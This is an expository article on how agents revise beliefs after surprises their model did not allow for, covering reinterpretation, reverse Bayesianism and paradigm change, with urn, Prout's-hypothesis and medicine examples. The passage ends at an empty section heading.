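# Responding to surprises outside a world model: reinterpret the observation, add new states, or replace the model

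## The problem and the three responses

An agent that acts under uncertainty, whether a person, a firm or a computer program, works from a list of ways the world might be. Philosophers and economists have exact rules for revising the agent's confidence in each possibility as evidence comes in. These rules don't cover observations that the list left out. In an example from *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010), Columbus could weigh up sinking, turning back, losing some ships or reaching India before he sailed, but he could not have listed finding an unknown continent.

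An agent that observes something its world model doesn't allow for has three broad options. It can explain the observation using possibilities already in the model, for example as an error of perception. It can add new possibilities and keep the rest of its beliefs. Or it can replace the model with another. Researchers have mostly studied each option in a separate literature with its own vocabulary, so comparing the three requires some common definitions.

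### States, probabilities and Bayes' rule

An agent repeatedly draws one ball from an urn, looks at it and puts it back. It believes that the urn holds only red and blue balls, two red for every blue, so it distinguishes two *states* for the next draw, "the ball is red" and "the ball is blue". States exclude one another, and the agent assumes that one of them must be true. Together they make up the *state space*. The agent assigns each state a probability, a number between 0 and 1 that measures its confidence in that state. The probabilities add up to 1, with 2/3 for red and 1/3 for blue. The probabilities an agent holds before a piece of evidence arrives are its *prior*. Its *model* is the state space, the probabilities and any other assumptions it uses to predict draws, such as that nobody changes the contents of the urn between draws.

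The standard rule for changing probabilities in the light of evidence is *conditionalization*, or updating by Bayes' rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks it into two main steps. First, the agent sets the probability of every state that the evidence excludes to zero. Then it multiplies the probabilities of the remaining states by a common factor, so that they add up to 1. Suppose for a moment that half the red balls have a notch and no blue ball does. There are three states (notched red, smooth red, blue), each with probability 1/3. The agent reaches in without looking and feels a smooth ball. Notched red drops to zero, the other two states have 2/3 between them, and multiplying by 3/2 brings each to 1/2. Smooth red and blue remain equally probable, as they should, since a smooth surface fits both equally well. Conditionalization always preserves the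 ratios between the probabilities of the remaining states.

In symbols, if *E* is the evidence and *X* is any event (a set of states),

$$P_{\text{new}}(X)=\frac{P(X\cap E)}{P(E)}$$

where *X* ∩ *E* is the set of states in which both hold. The division works only if *P*(*E*) is greater than zero. Suppose the agent can describe *E* but gives it probability zero, which makes *E* a *null event*. The first step then wipes out every state that had any probability, the second step has nothing left to scale up, and the formula comes to 0/0. Ortoleva (2010), in *Modeling the Change of Paradigm*, lists this as one of two well-known limitations of Bayes' rule. The other is empirical: people overreact to news that they had thought merely improbable.

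An agent that is *unaware* of an event can't assign it any probability *P*(*E*), even zero. For example, an agent that lacks the concept of green has no set of states corresponding to "the ball is green", so it has no *E* to put into the formula. Karni and Vierø describe the general problem as a universe that can only shrink. Each piece of news removes states, and updating never adds a state or raises the probability of a null event above zero.

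### Unlikely, null and unconceived surprises

Suppose the agent draws a ball that looks green. How serious a problem this is depends on what the agent believed beforehand. If it knows that it sometimes misperceives colours, it may have given "the ball looks green" a probability of a little under 1 per cent. The surprise is then *unlikely*, and conditionalization handles it as usual, although it multiplies the probabilities of the remaining possibilities by just over 100. A second agent knows what a green ball is but completely trusts the label on the urn and gives green probability zero, so its surprise is *null*. A third agent has only ever seen red and blue, so its surprise is *unconceived*.

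Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016), in *Unknowns, Black Swans and Keynesian Uncertainty*, use roulette to illustrate the difference between null and unconceived outcomes. American wheels have a pocket marked 00 that European wheels lack. A gambler who knows both kinds but wrongly believes she is playing on a European wheel has thought of 00 and ruled it out, while one who has never heard of the American wheel has not thought of 00. When the ball lands there, the first gambler can see at once which of her beliefs was false, but the second has no such belief to identify. Bad reasoning can also rule out an ordinary outcome, as when a gambler sees 12 come up three times running and decides that it cannot come up again.

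The second gambler lacks a concept, and more of the information she already collects would not supply it. Tada (2026) makes the same point with cholera in *Partially Endogenous State Space Expansion Model of Growing Awareness*. The bacillus existed long before Robert Koch identified it in 1883, but until somebody had the concept, nobody could even describe a state of the world in which bacteria had contaminated the well.

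Psychologists and neuroscientists have mostly measured surprise at observations that are possible but unlikely under the agent's model. Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022), in *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, collected eighteen mathematical definitions. Some measure the mismatch between a prediction and an observation, some the probability that the environment has changed, and some the size of the resulting change in belief. Others correct for how confident the agent was. They compare all eighteen in a framework that assumes the model already includes the observation as a possibility.

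Philosophers have given null events more attention, partly because assigning probability zero is not always a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias. An agent that spreads its confidence evenly over all biases from 0 to 1 gives each interval a probability equal to its length. A single point has no length, so "the coin is exactly fair" gets probability zero. Yet the agent can sensibly hold that *if* the coin is fair, heads has probability 1/2. There are three repairs. The first takes conditional probabilities as basic, so the agent can have probabilities given *E* even when *E* is null. The second replaces the zero with an infinitesimal, a number above zero but below every positive real number. The third approaches the null event through a series of ever narrower events with positive probability and takes the limit, though different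 series can give different answers.

In *Unintended Consequences*, Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026) apply the first repair to an agent that cannot explain what it sees with any of its causal theories. They give the agent a *conditional probability system*, which is a family of probability functions, one for each event it might learn. The functions must be consistent with one another under Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. When the function in use gives the evidence probability zero, the agent switches to another function in the family. The paper interprets the functions held in reserve as the theorist's description of what the agent would do, because the agent need not have foreseen the situation. All of these repairs require the agent or the theorist to supply a description of the event.

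### Telling unawareness from probability zero

*Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility* (Schipper, 2009) shows that choices can distinguish being unaware of an event from believing that it is null, meaning that it has zero probability. An agent is unaware of an event if and only if it acts as if both the event and its complement (the event's not happening) were null. The two are easy to confuse because an agent that has never thought of green balls and an agent that is certain there are none will both fail to prepare for one. A referee quoted in the paper reported a folk wisdom that unawareness is "often nothing but another name for 0-probability belief".

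His example is a buyer who can acquire a firm under one of three contracts. They are identical except for a clause about a possible lawsuit, which changes what the deal is worth to her:

| | Lawsuit | No lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Contract 1 | 80 | 100 |
| Contract 2 | 100 | 100 |
| Contract 3 | 100 | 80 |

A buyer who is certain that no lawsuit will come is indifferent between contracts 1 and 2, because they differ only if there is a lawsuit. She strictly prefers contract 2 to contract 3, under which she is certain to lose 20. A buyer who is certain that the lawsuit will come shows the reverse pattern. To be indifferent among all three contracts, a buyer would have to give both "lawsuit" and "no lawsuit" probability zero, which is impossible because the two probabilities must add up to 1. But a buyer who skimmed the clause and never thought about lawsuits values every contract at 100, so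 she is indifferent among all three.

The same test distinguishes the agents at the urn. The agent that trusts the label would, as Schipper (2025) puts it in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, happily bet its entire wealth on "not green". The agent without the concept of green treats bets on and against green alike, as clauses that make no difference. In Schipper's theory, the probability of an event beyond the agent's awareness is undefined. A modeller can assign zero to all such events and still predict the same choices, but the zeros are then the modeller's convention and not the agent's beliefs. Nobody could sincerely say, "I give this event probability zero because I am unaware of it."

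In practice, the experiment may remove the unawareness it is meant to measure, because a buyer who reads the lawsuit clause with care has now thought of lawsuits. Schipper concedes this, but notes that an observer might still find evidence of the earlier unawareness if the buyer picks *f* over *g* and *g* over *h*, and then, after *h* has made her think of the new event, picks *h* over *f*. Such a cycle shows that her awareness grew, but not which event she had been missing. The test also assumes that she maximises expected utility at every level of awareness, so it cannot establish both that assumption and her unawareness at the same time.

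### Three responses to one green ball

*Reinterpretation* explains the surprise with states already in the model. The ball was red or blue, and the agent misread it as green. Suppose the agent misreads 0.1 per cent of red balls as green, and 2 per cent of blue ones. The probability that the ball is red and looks green is 2/3 × 0.001, or about 0.0007. For blue it is 1/3 × 0.02, or about 0.0067. The total is about 0.0073, so the probability that this ball is blue is 10/11, even though red balls are twice as common. The agent has learned nothing about the urn and leaves its model unchanged, so for the next draw it still expects red with probability 2/3 and blue with probability 1/3.

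*Accommodation* accepts the observation as accurate and enlarges the state space. The ball was green, and the next one may be green as well. If the agent gives green a probability of 1/5 on the next draw, 4/5 remains for the old colours. Dividing that in the old ratio of two to one gives red 8/15, blue 4/15 and green 3/15. Economists call the rule that growing awareness leaves the old ratios unchanged *reverse Bayesianism*. The rule does not determine the 1/5, so the agent has to get that figure from somewhere else. The agent gives up the belief that its list of states was complete and becomes less confident in each old state. It keeps the ratio of red to blue and still assumes that the contents are fixed. Karni and Vierø defend this approach by arguing that a falsified model "need not be discarded", because experience gathered under it can still guide choices in the larger one.

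*Paradigm change* replaces the current prior or model with a different one. In the urn example, the agent stops assuming that the contents are fixed, because somebody may have been swapping balls between draws. If so, the draws that supported "two red for every blue" may not reflect what the urn holds now, and the agent has no special reason to expect that ratio in the next draw. An agent with no idea what went into the urn might start again from 1/3 for each colour. An agent that suspects somebody of adding many green balls would give green a much higher probability. Either way, the agent accepts the observation and gives up much of what it had learned about the urn.

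The last label comes from Ortoleva, whose agent looks for a new prior when the old one made the news too improbable. His term for the alternative, "business as usual", is narrower than reinterpretation because it means only ordinary conditionalization on news to which the prior gave a probability above some threshold. The green-looking ball had a probability of 0.73 per cent, so Ortoleva's agent would conditionalize on it if the threshold were 0.5 per cent but would choose a new prior if it were 1 per cent. An agent that reinterprets would explain the observation as a misreading in both cases, however improbable it was.

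### Where the borders blur

The agent at the urn could easily reinterpret its observation because it had already considered that it might misread the ball. An agent that had never considered this would first have to split "the ball is blue" into "blue and looks blue" and "blue but looks green". Making this finer distinction is accommodation, even if the agent then concludes that no green ball exists.

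Whether a response counts as a paradigm change also depends on what the model already contained. The agent that Modirshanechi and colleagues describe assumes from the start that its environment may change abruptly at any moment, with some fixed probability, and that new conditions then replace the old ones. Suppose the agent at the urn allows a 1 per cent chance before the draw that somebody has swapped the contents for equal numbers of red, blue and green balls. After it sees green, the probability of a swap rises to a little under a third, and the remaining probability is that it misread a ball from the old urn. The agent may end up believing that the contents changed, but only by applying Bayes' rule to a possibility its model already included. The same belief would count as a paradigm change only if the agent's model had not allowed for swaps.

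Whether an event counts as null or unconceived can even depend on who describes it. Halpern and colleagues tell the story of a colonial governor in India who paid a bounty for dead cobras, which led people to breed them and so increased the number of snakes. In their formal treatment, no causal model the governor considered could produce that outcome, so it had probability zero. They add that one could equally well describe him as unaware that anyone might breed snakes.

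Adding a concept can also rule out old states. In Tada's example, a person comes to realise that an intruder always makes the dog bark. The person had considered "there is an intruder and the dog is silent" possible, but its probability must now fall to zero. Its ratio to the probabilities of the other states cannot be preserved, so enlarging the model also means rejecting part of it. Schipper (2025) deliberately combines enlargement with rejection. His agent has some confidence in each of several priors and acts on the one it trusts most. When it becomes aware of something new, it extends all of them to the larger state space and may then switch to the extension of a different prior.

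An agent may also have set aside probability for a *catch-all*, which covers whatever it has not thought of. In an urn example from Schipper, the agent starts with probability 1/2 on red, 1/4 on blue and 1/4 on "a new colour". The agent had no concept of green, but when a green ball turns up, it divides that last 1/4 between green and the colours still unseen and leaves the probabilities of red and blue unchanged.

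## Explaining a surprise within the existing model

When the agent at the urn saw a ball that looked green, at least one of two assumptions had to be wrong: that the urn held only red and blue balls, or that the agent saw colours correctly. Scientists face the same difficulty when a prediction fails, because they derive it from both the theory they want to test and *auxiliary assumptions*, such as that the instruments work and that nothing else disturbs the result. The failure shows that the theory or at least one auxiliary assumption is false, but not which. Philosophers call this the *Duhem problem*, after the French physicist Pierre Duhem, who described it in 1906. Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, quotes his warning that a physicist who blames the theory implicitly accepts all the other assumptions, so the conclusion is only as sound as the physicist's confidence in them.

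Scientists who reinterpret a surprising observation keep their theory and attribute the surprise to a faulty auxiliary assumption. Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, argues that Bayes' rule often requires this. Historians and philosophers such as Thomas Kuhn and Imre Lakatos had drawn attention to scientists who did it, and many commentators had taken it as a sign of dogmatism.

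### Prout's hypothesis and the weight of chlorine

In 1815 the English doctor William Prout conjectured that every atom is made up of a whole number of hydrogen atoms. Many atomic weights, measured relative to hydrogen, were close to whole numbers, but chlorine's was 35.83. Prout and his followers kept the hypothesis and attributed the discrepancy to measurement error. In 1989 the philosophers Colin Howson and Peter Urbach used Dorling's method to work out whether this was reasonable. *The Bayesian approach* (Chalmers, 1999) reports their figures.

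They gave the hypothesis a probability of 0.9 because Prout's followers were convinced of it. They gave the auxiliary assumption that the measurements were accurate a probability of 0.6, because chemists knew that their samples contained impurities and that measurements of the same element disagreed. If the two are independent, multiplying the probabilities gives a prior for each of the four combinations in the table below.

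The calculation also needs the probability of the reading of 35.83 under each combination. The reading is impossible if the hypothesis is true and the measurements are accurate. If the hypothesis is false and the measurements are accurate, Howson and Urbach assumed that atomic weights fall at random between whole numbers, so a particular reading to two decimal places has a probability of 0.01. Their published results imply a probability of 0.01 if the hypothesis is false and the measurements are poor, and 0.02 if the hypothesis is true but the measurements are poor. The higher figure makes sense because a poor measurement of a true value of 36 is more likely to land near 36 than far from it.

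| Hypothesis | Measurements | Prior | Probability of 35.83 | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Accurate | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| True | Poor | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.0072 | 0.878 |
| False | Accurate | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.0006 | 0.073 |
| False | Poor | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.0004 | 0.049 |

The last column shows each product divided by their total, 0.0082. The probability of Prout's hypothesis falls only from 0.9 to 0.878, while the probability that the measurements are accurate falls from 0.6 to 0.073. On these figures, Prout's followers were right to doubt the measurements.

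The outcome depends heavily on how well rival theories explain the surprise. Suppose chemists had known of a rival that gave 35.83 a probability of 0.5 if the measurements were accurate. Replacing 0.01 with 0.5 in the third row would cut the probability of Prout's hypothesis to 0.19 and raise that of accurate measurements to 0.80.

Dorling reached the same conclusion about his own example, in which an unpredicted acceleration of the Moon led astronomers to suspect tidal friction rather than doubt Newton's theory. In his calculation, the probability of Newton's theory fell from 0.9 to 0.897, while that of the auxiliary assumption, that friction and similar influences are negligible, fell from 0.6 to 0.003. When he swapped the starting values, the theory fell from 0.6 to 0.56 and the auxiliary assumption from 0.9 to 0.067. The observation therefore counted mainly against the auxiliary assumption,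 even when that assumption had started out more probable than the theory. The deciding factor was his estimate that theories predicting the effect held only about 2 per cent of the probability assigned to Newton's rivals.

A theory loses more credibility when its rivals easily predict the surprise. Marx predicted that workers' living standards would fall over the long run under capitalism, but they rose. Dorling estimates that rival theories gave this rise a probability close to 1, so no auxiliary assumption could save Marx's theory from a large loss of credibility.

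### Whether the numbers are chosen to fit

Mayo calls such calculations homework problems because the philosopher already knows which assumption the scientists blamed and has to find probabilities that give that result. A scientist who swapped the theory and the auxiliary assumption throughout the calculation, including in the likelihoods, would reach the opposite verdict by the same arithmetic. In Mayo's view, the Duhem problem returns as the problem of justifying the probabilities used.

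Dorling replies that the inputs should be historically plausible guesses, chosen without regard to the answer they produce, and that the conclusion should survive reasonable changes to them. Howson and Urbach tested this for Prout's hypothesis. Champion (2018), in *The Duhem Problem*, reports that when they gave the hypothesis a starting probability of 0.7 instead of 0.9, it ended at 0.65 and the accuracy of the measurements at 0.21. This result is a reply to the charge of fine-tuning, but it doesn't show that anyone ought to have started at 0.9 or 0.7. Champion notes that continental chemists were always sceptical of Prout's hypothesis. A chemist who started at 0.3 and accepted all the other figures would have ended at 0.26 for the hypothesis and 0.45 for the measurements, and would have had little reason to blame the measurements in particular.

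Chalmers objects more specifically that Prout's evidence, the nearly whole-number weights of other elements, came from the same techniques that his followers now gave only a 0.073 probability of being accurate. If the techniques were that bad, much of the case for giving the hypothesis a prior probability of 0.9 disappears, and so does the assumption that the hypothesis and the measurements are independent. A defender could narrow the auxiliary assumption to "this measurement of chlorine is accurate", but would then need some reason to think chlorine was harder to measure than the other elements, and there is little in the data to suggest this. *Prout's hypothesis*, a set of exercises from Le Moyne College, reports that the uncertainty in the density of chlorine was about half the density of hydrogen, so nobody could tell whether chlorine's density was a whole multiple of hydrogen's. That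 is reason to doubt the chlorine figure even without assuming Prout was right, but most of his other data were also too imprecise and gave his hypothesis very little support.

Mayo would have scientists test the auxiliary assumption separately. She distinguishes having evidence that an instrument is faulty from lacking good evidence that it is sound, and a surprise alone seems to her to justify at most the second. Yet an agent whose probability for the auxiliary drops to 0.003 firmly believes that it is false. The agent at the urn could follow her advice by looking at balls of known colour in the same light. A Bayesian can do this too, and use the results to get better error rates. The disagreement is about what to conclude before anyone runs the test, when Mayo would often leave the blame unassigned but Bayes' rule always divides it.

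### How many green reports are enough

If we know the error rates, we can calculate when it stops being reasonable to explain a surprise as an error. Suppose an onlooker who knows what green is watches the agent draw from the urn and hears it report each colour. The onlooker is nearly sure the agent is right about the urn's contents, but gives odds of 1 to 1000 that a fifth of the balls are green and the rest are red and blue in the old ratio.

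If there are no green balls, the agent's misreadings make it report green on about 0.73 per cent of draws, as before. Suppose it also recognises green balls correctly 97 per cent of the time. If a fifth of the balls are green, the probability of a green report is then 0.2 × 0.97 + 0.8 × 0.0073, or about 0.2. A green report is therefore about 27 times as probable if the urn contains green balls (0.2 divided by 0.0073). By Bayes' rule, each such report multiplies the onlooker's odds by 27, provided that the errors are independent. After *n* green reports in a row,

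$$\text{odds on green balls}=\frac{1}{1000}\times 27^{\,n}$$

This gives odds of about 0.03 after one green report, 0.7 after two and 20 after three. The onlooker should put the first report down to a misreading. After the second, the two explanations are nearly equally likely, and after the third, the onlooker should be about 95 per cent sure that the urn contains green balls. Each red or blue report multiplies the odds by about 0.8, so about fifteen of them cancel one green report.

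An onlooker who started out more sceptical would change their mind only a little later. One who initially gave green balls a one-in-a-million chance would need five green reports in a row, instead of three, to think them more likely than not.

Correlated errors delay it much more. Suppose misreadings mostly come from poor light, which lasts for several draws, so that one misreading raises the chance of another from 0.73 per cent to 10 per cent. The second and third green reports then multiply the odds by only about 2 each, and after three reports the odds are still roughly 9 to 1 against green balls. An onlooker who wrongly treated the errors as independent would be 95 per cent sure of green on the same evidence. Asking a second observer or moving the urn to better light would therefore be more informative than another draw under the same lamp.

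An agent that is unaware of green can't do this calculation, because it has no hypothesis about green balls to assign starting odds to. It has to divide all its confidence between misread red balls and misread blue ones, however many odd-looking balls turn up. An agent that gives green balls probability zero is also stuck, because multiplying zero by 27 still gives zero. Either agent could notice that its model fits badly, because three misreadings in three draws have a probability of about 4 in 10 million if errors are independent. But neither can use Bayes' rule to shift confidence away from misreading, because neither gives any other explanation a probability above zero.

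The same limit applies to the calculation about chlorine. Working out how a surprise affects a theory requires the probability of the surprise if the theory is false, and "the theory is false" is a catch-all that includes rivals nobody has invented. The philosopher Wesley Salmon, whom Mayo quotes, thought this probability "utterly intractable", because estimating it would mean predicting the future of science. He preferred to compare two named theories, because the catch-all then cancels out. Howson and Urbach can answer that their figures describe what Prout's followers believed, and that the only alternative these chemists considered was a random spread of weights. Their verdict is then reasonable for someone who considers only that alternative, but adding others could have reversed it, as the imaginary rival above did.

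### Updating without complete trust

So far the error rates have been fixed and known. Often an agent has only a source's claim about them, and a surprise may lead it to doubt the source. *Belief Updating Without Complete Trust* (Noor and Yang, 2026) derives a rule for this case from axioms about choice. The agent has a prior *p* over a fixed set of states. A source states the probability σ(*s* | ω) of each signal *s* in each state ω, and the agent then receives a signal.

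An agent that trusts the source completely applies Bayes' rule to σ. The stated probabilities then affect its new beliefs only through their ratios. If the source had said the signal was a thousand times less likely in every state, the agent would end up with the same beliefs. Noor and Yang call this property *Homogeneity* and treat it as the mark of complete trust. They show that an agent satisfies Homogeneity and four other axioms exactly when it is a Bayesian who takes σ at face value. The discussion below relies mainly on two of those four. Under the first, an agent that would prefer an option whichever of two processes had produced the signal must also prefer it when it doesn't know which process did. Under the second, a less informative signal must leave the agent's choices closer to what they would have been before the signal.

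Noor and Yang then drop Homogeneity and keep the rest. The agent must now behave as if

$$P_{\text{new}}(\omega)\;\propto\;\big[\tau\,\sigma(s\mid\omega)+(1-\tau)\,\rho(s\mid\omega)\big]\,p(\omega)$$

where the sign ∝ means that the results still have to be rescaled to add up to 1. The number τ, above 0 and at most 1, is the agent's trust in the source. The function ρ is its alternative theory of where signals come from. The agent is still a Bayesian, but it is also uncertain about the process that produced the signal. Its trust changes too, rising if the signal was more probable under σ than under ρ and falling if it was less probable.

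Their example is a text message, apparently from a sibling, that asks for money. If the sibling texts often, the message is probably genuine. If the sibling rarely texts, the same message suggests a scam, even though needing money multiplies the probability of a text by the same factor in both cases. They add that this doubt need not reduce the message's effect, since an unusual text could also point to an emergency.

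The urn example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a technician tells the agent that its sensor shows 2 per cent of blue balls and 0.1 per cent of red ones as green. The agent assigns probability 0.99 to these rates being right and 0.01 to the sensor being faulty and showing green on 5 per cent of draws whatever the colour. After a green reading, it gives blue a probability of 0.87, slightly below the 0.91 that complete trust would produce. If the technician instead states rates a hundred times smaller, 0.02 and 0.001 per cent, their ratio is unchanged, so a fully trusting agent would still give blue 0.91. But the doubtful agent's trust in the stated rates falls from 0.99 to 0.13 after the green reading, and it gives blue only 0.41, not far above the 1/3 it started with.

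Noor and Yang call this pattern *underreaction to surprises*, where a surprise is an unlikely signal. An agent underreacts if making a signal rarer, with the ratios unchanged, can only move its choices back towards those it would have made without the signal. An agent with incomplete trust underreacts in every case if and only if ρ is uninformative, meaning that, like the faulty sensor, it gives each signal the same probability in every state.

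Overreaction is harder to produce, and no ρ can produce it for every σ that the source might state. Leaving aside agents whose beliefs move in the opposite direction to the evidence, overreaction for one particular σ requires that, for each signal, ρ equals the stated probabilities multiplied by one constant, minus a second constant that is not negative. For example, multiplying the technician's original rates by 1.5 and subtracting 0.1 percentage points gives 2.9 per cent for blue and 0.05 per cent for red. A green reading then favours blue by 58 to 1 instead of 20 to 1. The agent gives more weight to this exaggerated interpretation of a signal when the source says the signal is rarer.

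Even if the source ruled the signal out completely, the agent can update on ρ alone, as long as ρ gives the signal some probability. This is still reinterpretation, because the states the agent cares about are the ones it began with. The agent can come to believe that its sensor is broken or that a thief has its sibling's phone, but it will never conclude that the ball was green, no matter how little it trusts the technician.

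### Whether anything could count against the model

If an agent can always blame a surprise on its senses, instruments or informants, it may seem that nothing could show its model to be wrong. Chalmers makes this objection to Howson and Urbach, arguing that a scientist who is dogmatic enough at the start can offset any adverse evidence. He argues that Howson and Urbach have no grounds for objecting to such a scientist, since they say they are "under no obligation to legislate" about starting probabilities.

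A small change to the table shows how this could happen. Suppose poor measurements were equally likely to give any value, so that the 0.02 becomes 0.01. The first awkward weight then lowers the probability of Prout's hypothesis from 0.9 to 0.78, but any number of later awkward weights obtained by the same methods leave it there, because all three remaining combinations make them equally probable. With the original 0.02, Prout's followers took more of a risk, because they assumed that bad measurements still tend to fall near whole numbers. A run of weights close to halfway between whole numbers would therefore have counted against the hypothesis.

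At the urn, each green report lowers the odds of the no-green hypothesis by a factor of 27 because the misreading rate stays at 0.73 per cent. If the agent decided afterwards that it must misread a fifth of all balls as green, that factor would fall to 1, and no number of green reports would count against its model. Testing its colour readings on balls of known colour would prevent this, which is a good reason to follow Mayo's advice even if one rejects her criticism of Bayesians. Chemists eventually did something similar. According to *Elements and Atoms*, another Le Moyne page, Prout's hypothesis led to ever more accurate measurements of atomic weights, which contradicted its original form, and various researchers then modified it.

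Howson and Urbach's partial answer is that a theory combined with an excuse can't be more probable than the excuse alone. For example, one of Galileo's opponents defended the idea that the Moon is a perfect sphere by claiming that invisible crystal covered its mountains. His theory was then at most as probable as the crystal. This limits anyone who finds the excuse implausible, but a determined believer may find it plausible.

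Noor and Yang add that an agent can lose money by making up excuses as it goes along. In their model the agent keeps the same τ and ρ whatever process the source states. An agent that varies them can violate the axiom about not knowing which of two processes produced the signal, and a bookmaker can exploit that. Suppose the agent would prefer option *f* to option *g* under either process, but prefers *g* while it doesn't know which process it is. The bookmaker charges it a small fee to swap *f* for *g*, reveals the process, and lets it swap back. The agent then holds *f* again but has lost the fee. Keeping τ and ρ the same doesn't make the excuse true, though, and an agent could keep a bad ρ for ever without losing money in this way.

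In a 1979 passage that Champion quotes, Dorling says that dismissing a failed prediction is justified only under "stringent conditions". These include that the theory's initial probability is well above 1/2 and that no plausible rival readily explains the result. Champion objects that this makes the method least useful when scientists most need it, in a contest between two major theories. The condition about rivals is also hard to verify, because an agent can check only the rivals it has already thought of.

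## Adding new states to the model

An agent that can't explain a surprise with any possibility it has already considered must add a new one and decide how probable it is. Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, quote the statistician Sandy Zabell, who wrote in 1992 that on the surface such an agent could only start from scratch, since "there are no old beliefs for the new to cohere with". Reverse Bayesianism avoids starting from scratch by keeping the ratios between the old probabilities the same. Karni and Vierø derived this rule from assumptions about how people choose, and their derivation starts a step earlier than most, by explaining where states come from.

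### Building states from acts and consequences

Decision theorists usually take a list of states as given. Karni and Vierø construct it from two other lists: the acts the agent could choose, and the consequences that those acts could have. A state assigns one consequence to every act. Suppose a patient can take an old medicine or a new one, and either may work or fail. There are four states:

| | Both work | Only old works | Only new works | Neither works |
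|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old medicine | works | works | fails | fails |
| New medicine | works | fails | works | fails |

In general, *n* consequences and *m* acts produce *n*<sup>*m*</sup> states.

Now the patient hears that medicines like these can damage the liver. Each medicine has three possible consequences instead of two, so there are 3² = 9 states. Adding five new states while keeping the four old ones is called *expansion*. Karni and Vierø's historical example is syphilis, which Europeans first encountered after the voyages to the New World. They already knew about sex and venereal disease, but not about this consequence.

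Suppose instead that the patient hears of a third medicine, which may also work or fail. Each of the four old states now splits in two, giving 2³ = 8 states. For example, "both work" becomes "all three work" and "the first two work but the third fails". This is called *refinement*. The invention of stock options had this effect because it gave investors a new way to make or lose money, although the gains and losses themselves were familiar.

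A person can also discover a link between an act and a consequence that were both already on the lists. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants out. Mosquitoes bred in the bowls and spread yellow fever. The doctors knew about both the bowls and the disease, but they didn't think one could lead to the other. In Karni and Vierø's terms, the state in which the bowls spread the disease was *conceivable* but not *feasible*, meaning that the doctors could have described it but gave it probability zero. Discovering such a link raises the state's probability above zero without adding any conceivable states.

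### The axioms and the ratio rule

Karni and Vierø assume that the agent maximises expected utility at each level of awareness, weighting the utility of each consequence by its probability. They then need assumptions that connect the agent's choices before and after its awareness grows.

One axiom, *invariant risk preferences*, says that learning of new outcomes doesn't change how the agent ranks gambles over the old ones. If a patient prefers a certain partial recovery to an even chance of full recovery or none, learning that liver damage is also possible doesn't change that preference. Another axiom, *awareness consistency*, covers pairs of options that have the same result in every new state and differ only in the old ones. The agent must rank them as it did before it knew of the new states. When new acts split an old state into several, a similar axiom requires the agent to rank bets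 on that old state as it did before the split.

The assumption about risk is redundant because it follows from awareness consistency and expected utility, although it looks like the more substantial of the two assumptions and experimenters have tested it, with mixed results. Karni and Vierø acknowledge the redundancy in *Reverse Bayesianism: A Generalization*, a 2020 paper with Quitzé Valenzuela-Stookey, and credit the proof to the economists Dominiak and Tserenjigmid. In the case of a new consequence, suppose one option pays lottery *p* in every old state, another pays lottery *q* there, and both pay the same thing in the new states. By awareness consistency, the agent ranks these options as it used to rank *p* and *q*. But the options differ only in which lottery they pay in the old states, so an agent that maximises expected utility must also rank them as it *now* ranks *p* and *q*. The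 old and new rankings of *p* and *q* therefore agree. Someone whose attitude to familiar risks changes on hearing of a new danger thus violates either awareness consistency or expected utility, and can't reject the assumption about risk on its own.

From these axioms Karni and Vierø prove that, for any two old states *s* and *t* with positive probability,

$$\frac{P_{\text{new}}(s)}{P_{\text{new}}(t)}=\frac{P_{\text{old}}(s)}{P_{\text{old}}(t)}$$

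After a refinement, the same equation holds if we replace *s* and *t* on the left with the groups of finer states they split into. The table applies this rule to the patient, using made-up probabilities.

| | Before | After hearing of liver damage | After hearing of a third medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both work | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.40 (third works 0.30, fails 0.10) |
| Only old works | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.10 (third works 0.05, fails 0.05) |
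| Only new works | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.30 (third works 0.20, fails 0.10) |
| Neither works | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.20 (third works 0.05, fails 0.15) |
| Some liver damage | none | 0.20 | none |

In the expansion, the patient gives the five new states a total probability of 0.2, so each old probability shrinks by a fifth. In the refinement, the four groups still cover every possibility, so their probabilities must add up to 1. Since the ratios between those probabilities are also fixed, each group keeps the probability of the old state it came from. In Schipper's terms, the old prior is the marginal of the new one.

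The name "reverse Bayesianism" fits because conditionalization reverses the expansion. Suppose the patient later learns that neither medicine can damage the liver. Conditionalization removes the five new states and divides the remaining probabilities by 0.8, which restores the original 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2. Karni and Vierø prove the same for new links like the one between water bowls and yellow fever. The null state gains some probability, and the probabilities of all the other states shrink by the same factor.

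The rule doesn't depend on expected utility. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Probabilistic Sophistication and Reverse Bayesianism*, derive it from weaker axioms, which imply only that the agent's choices reflect some probability distribution.

### The number the theorem leaves open

As with the green ball in the urn, the theorem doesn't determine the total probability of the new states, here 0.2. Nor does it determine how the patient spreads the 0.2 over the five new states, which can affect which medicine the patient should take. Let a success be worth 1, a failure 0 and liver damage −2. Reverse Bayesianism allows the patient to assign the whole 0.2 to "the new medicine damages the liver and the old one works", which gives the old medicine an expected utility of 0.60 and the new one 0.16. It also allows the patient to assign the whole 0.2 to "the old medicine damages the liver and the new one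 works", which gives the old medicine an expected utility of 0 and the new one 0.76.

Refinement leaves a similar gap. In the table, the third medicine works with probability 0.6, but a patient could have divided the four old states differently and got any probability from 0 to 1.

Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesianism has a gap too. It derives new probabilities from a prior but doesn't determine the prior, which economists infer from the agent's choices. They could likewise infer the probabilities of new states from choices made after the discovery. This is a fair answer for an economist describing someone's behaviour, but it is less useful to the patient, who has to settle on a probability before making any choice that would reveal it. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2022) close the gap by adding an assumption, according to Schipper.

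### Agents that expect to be surprised

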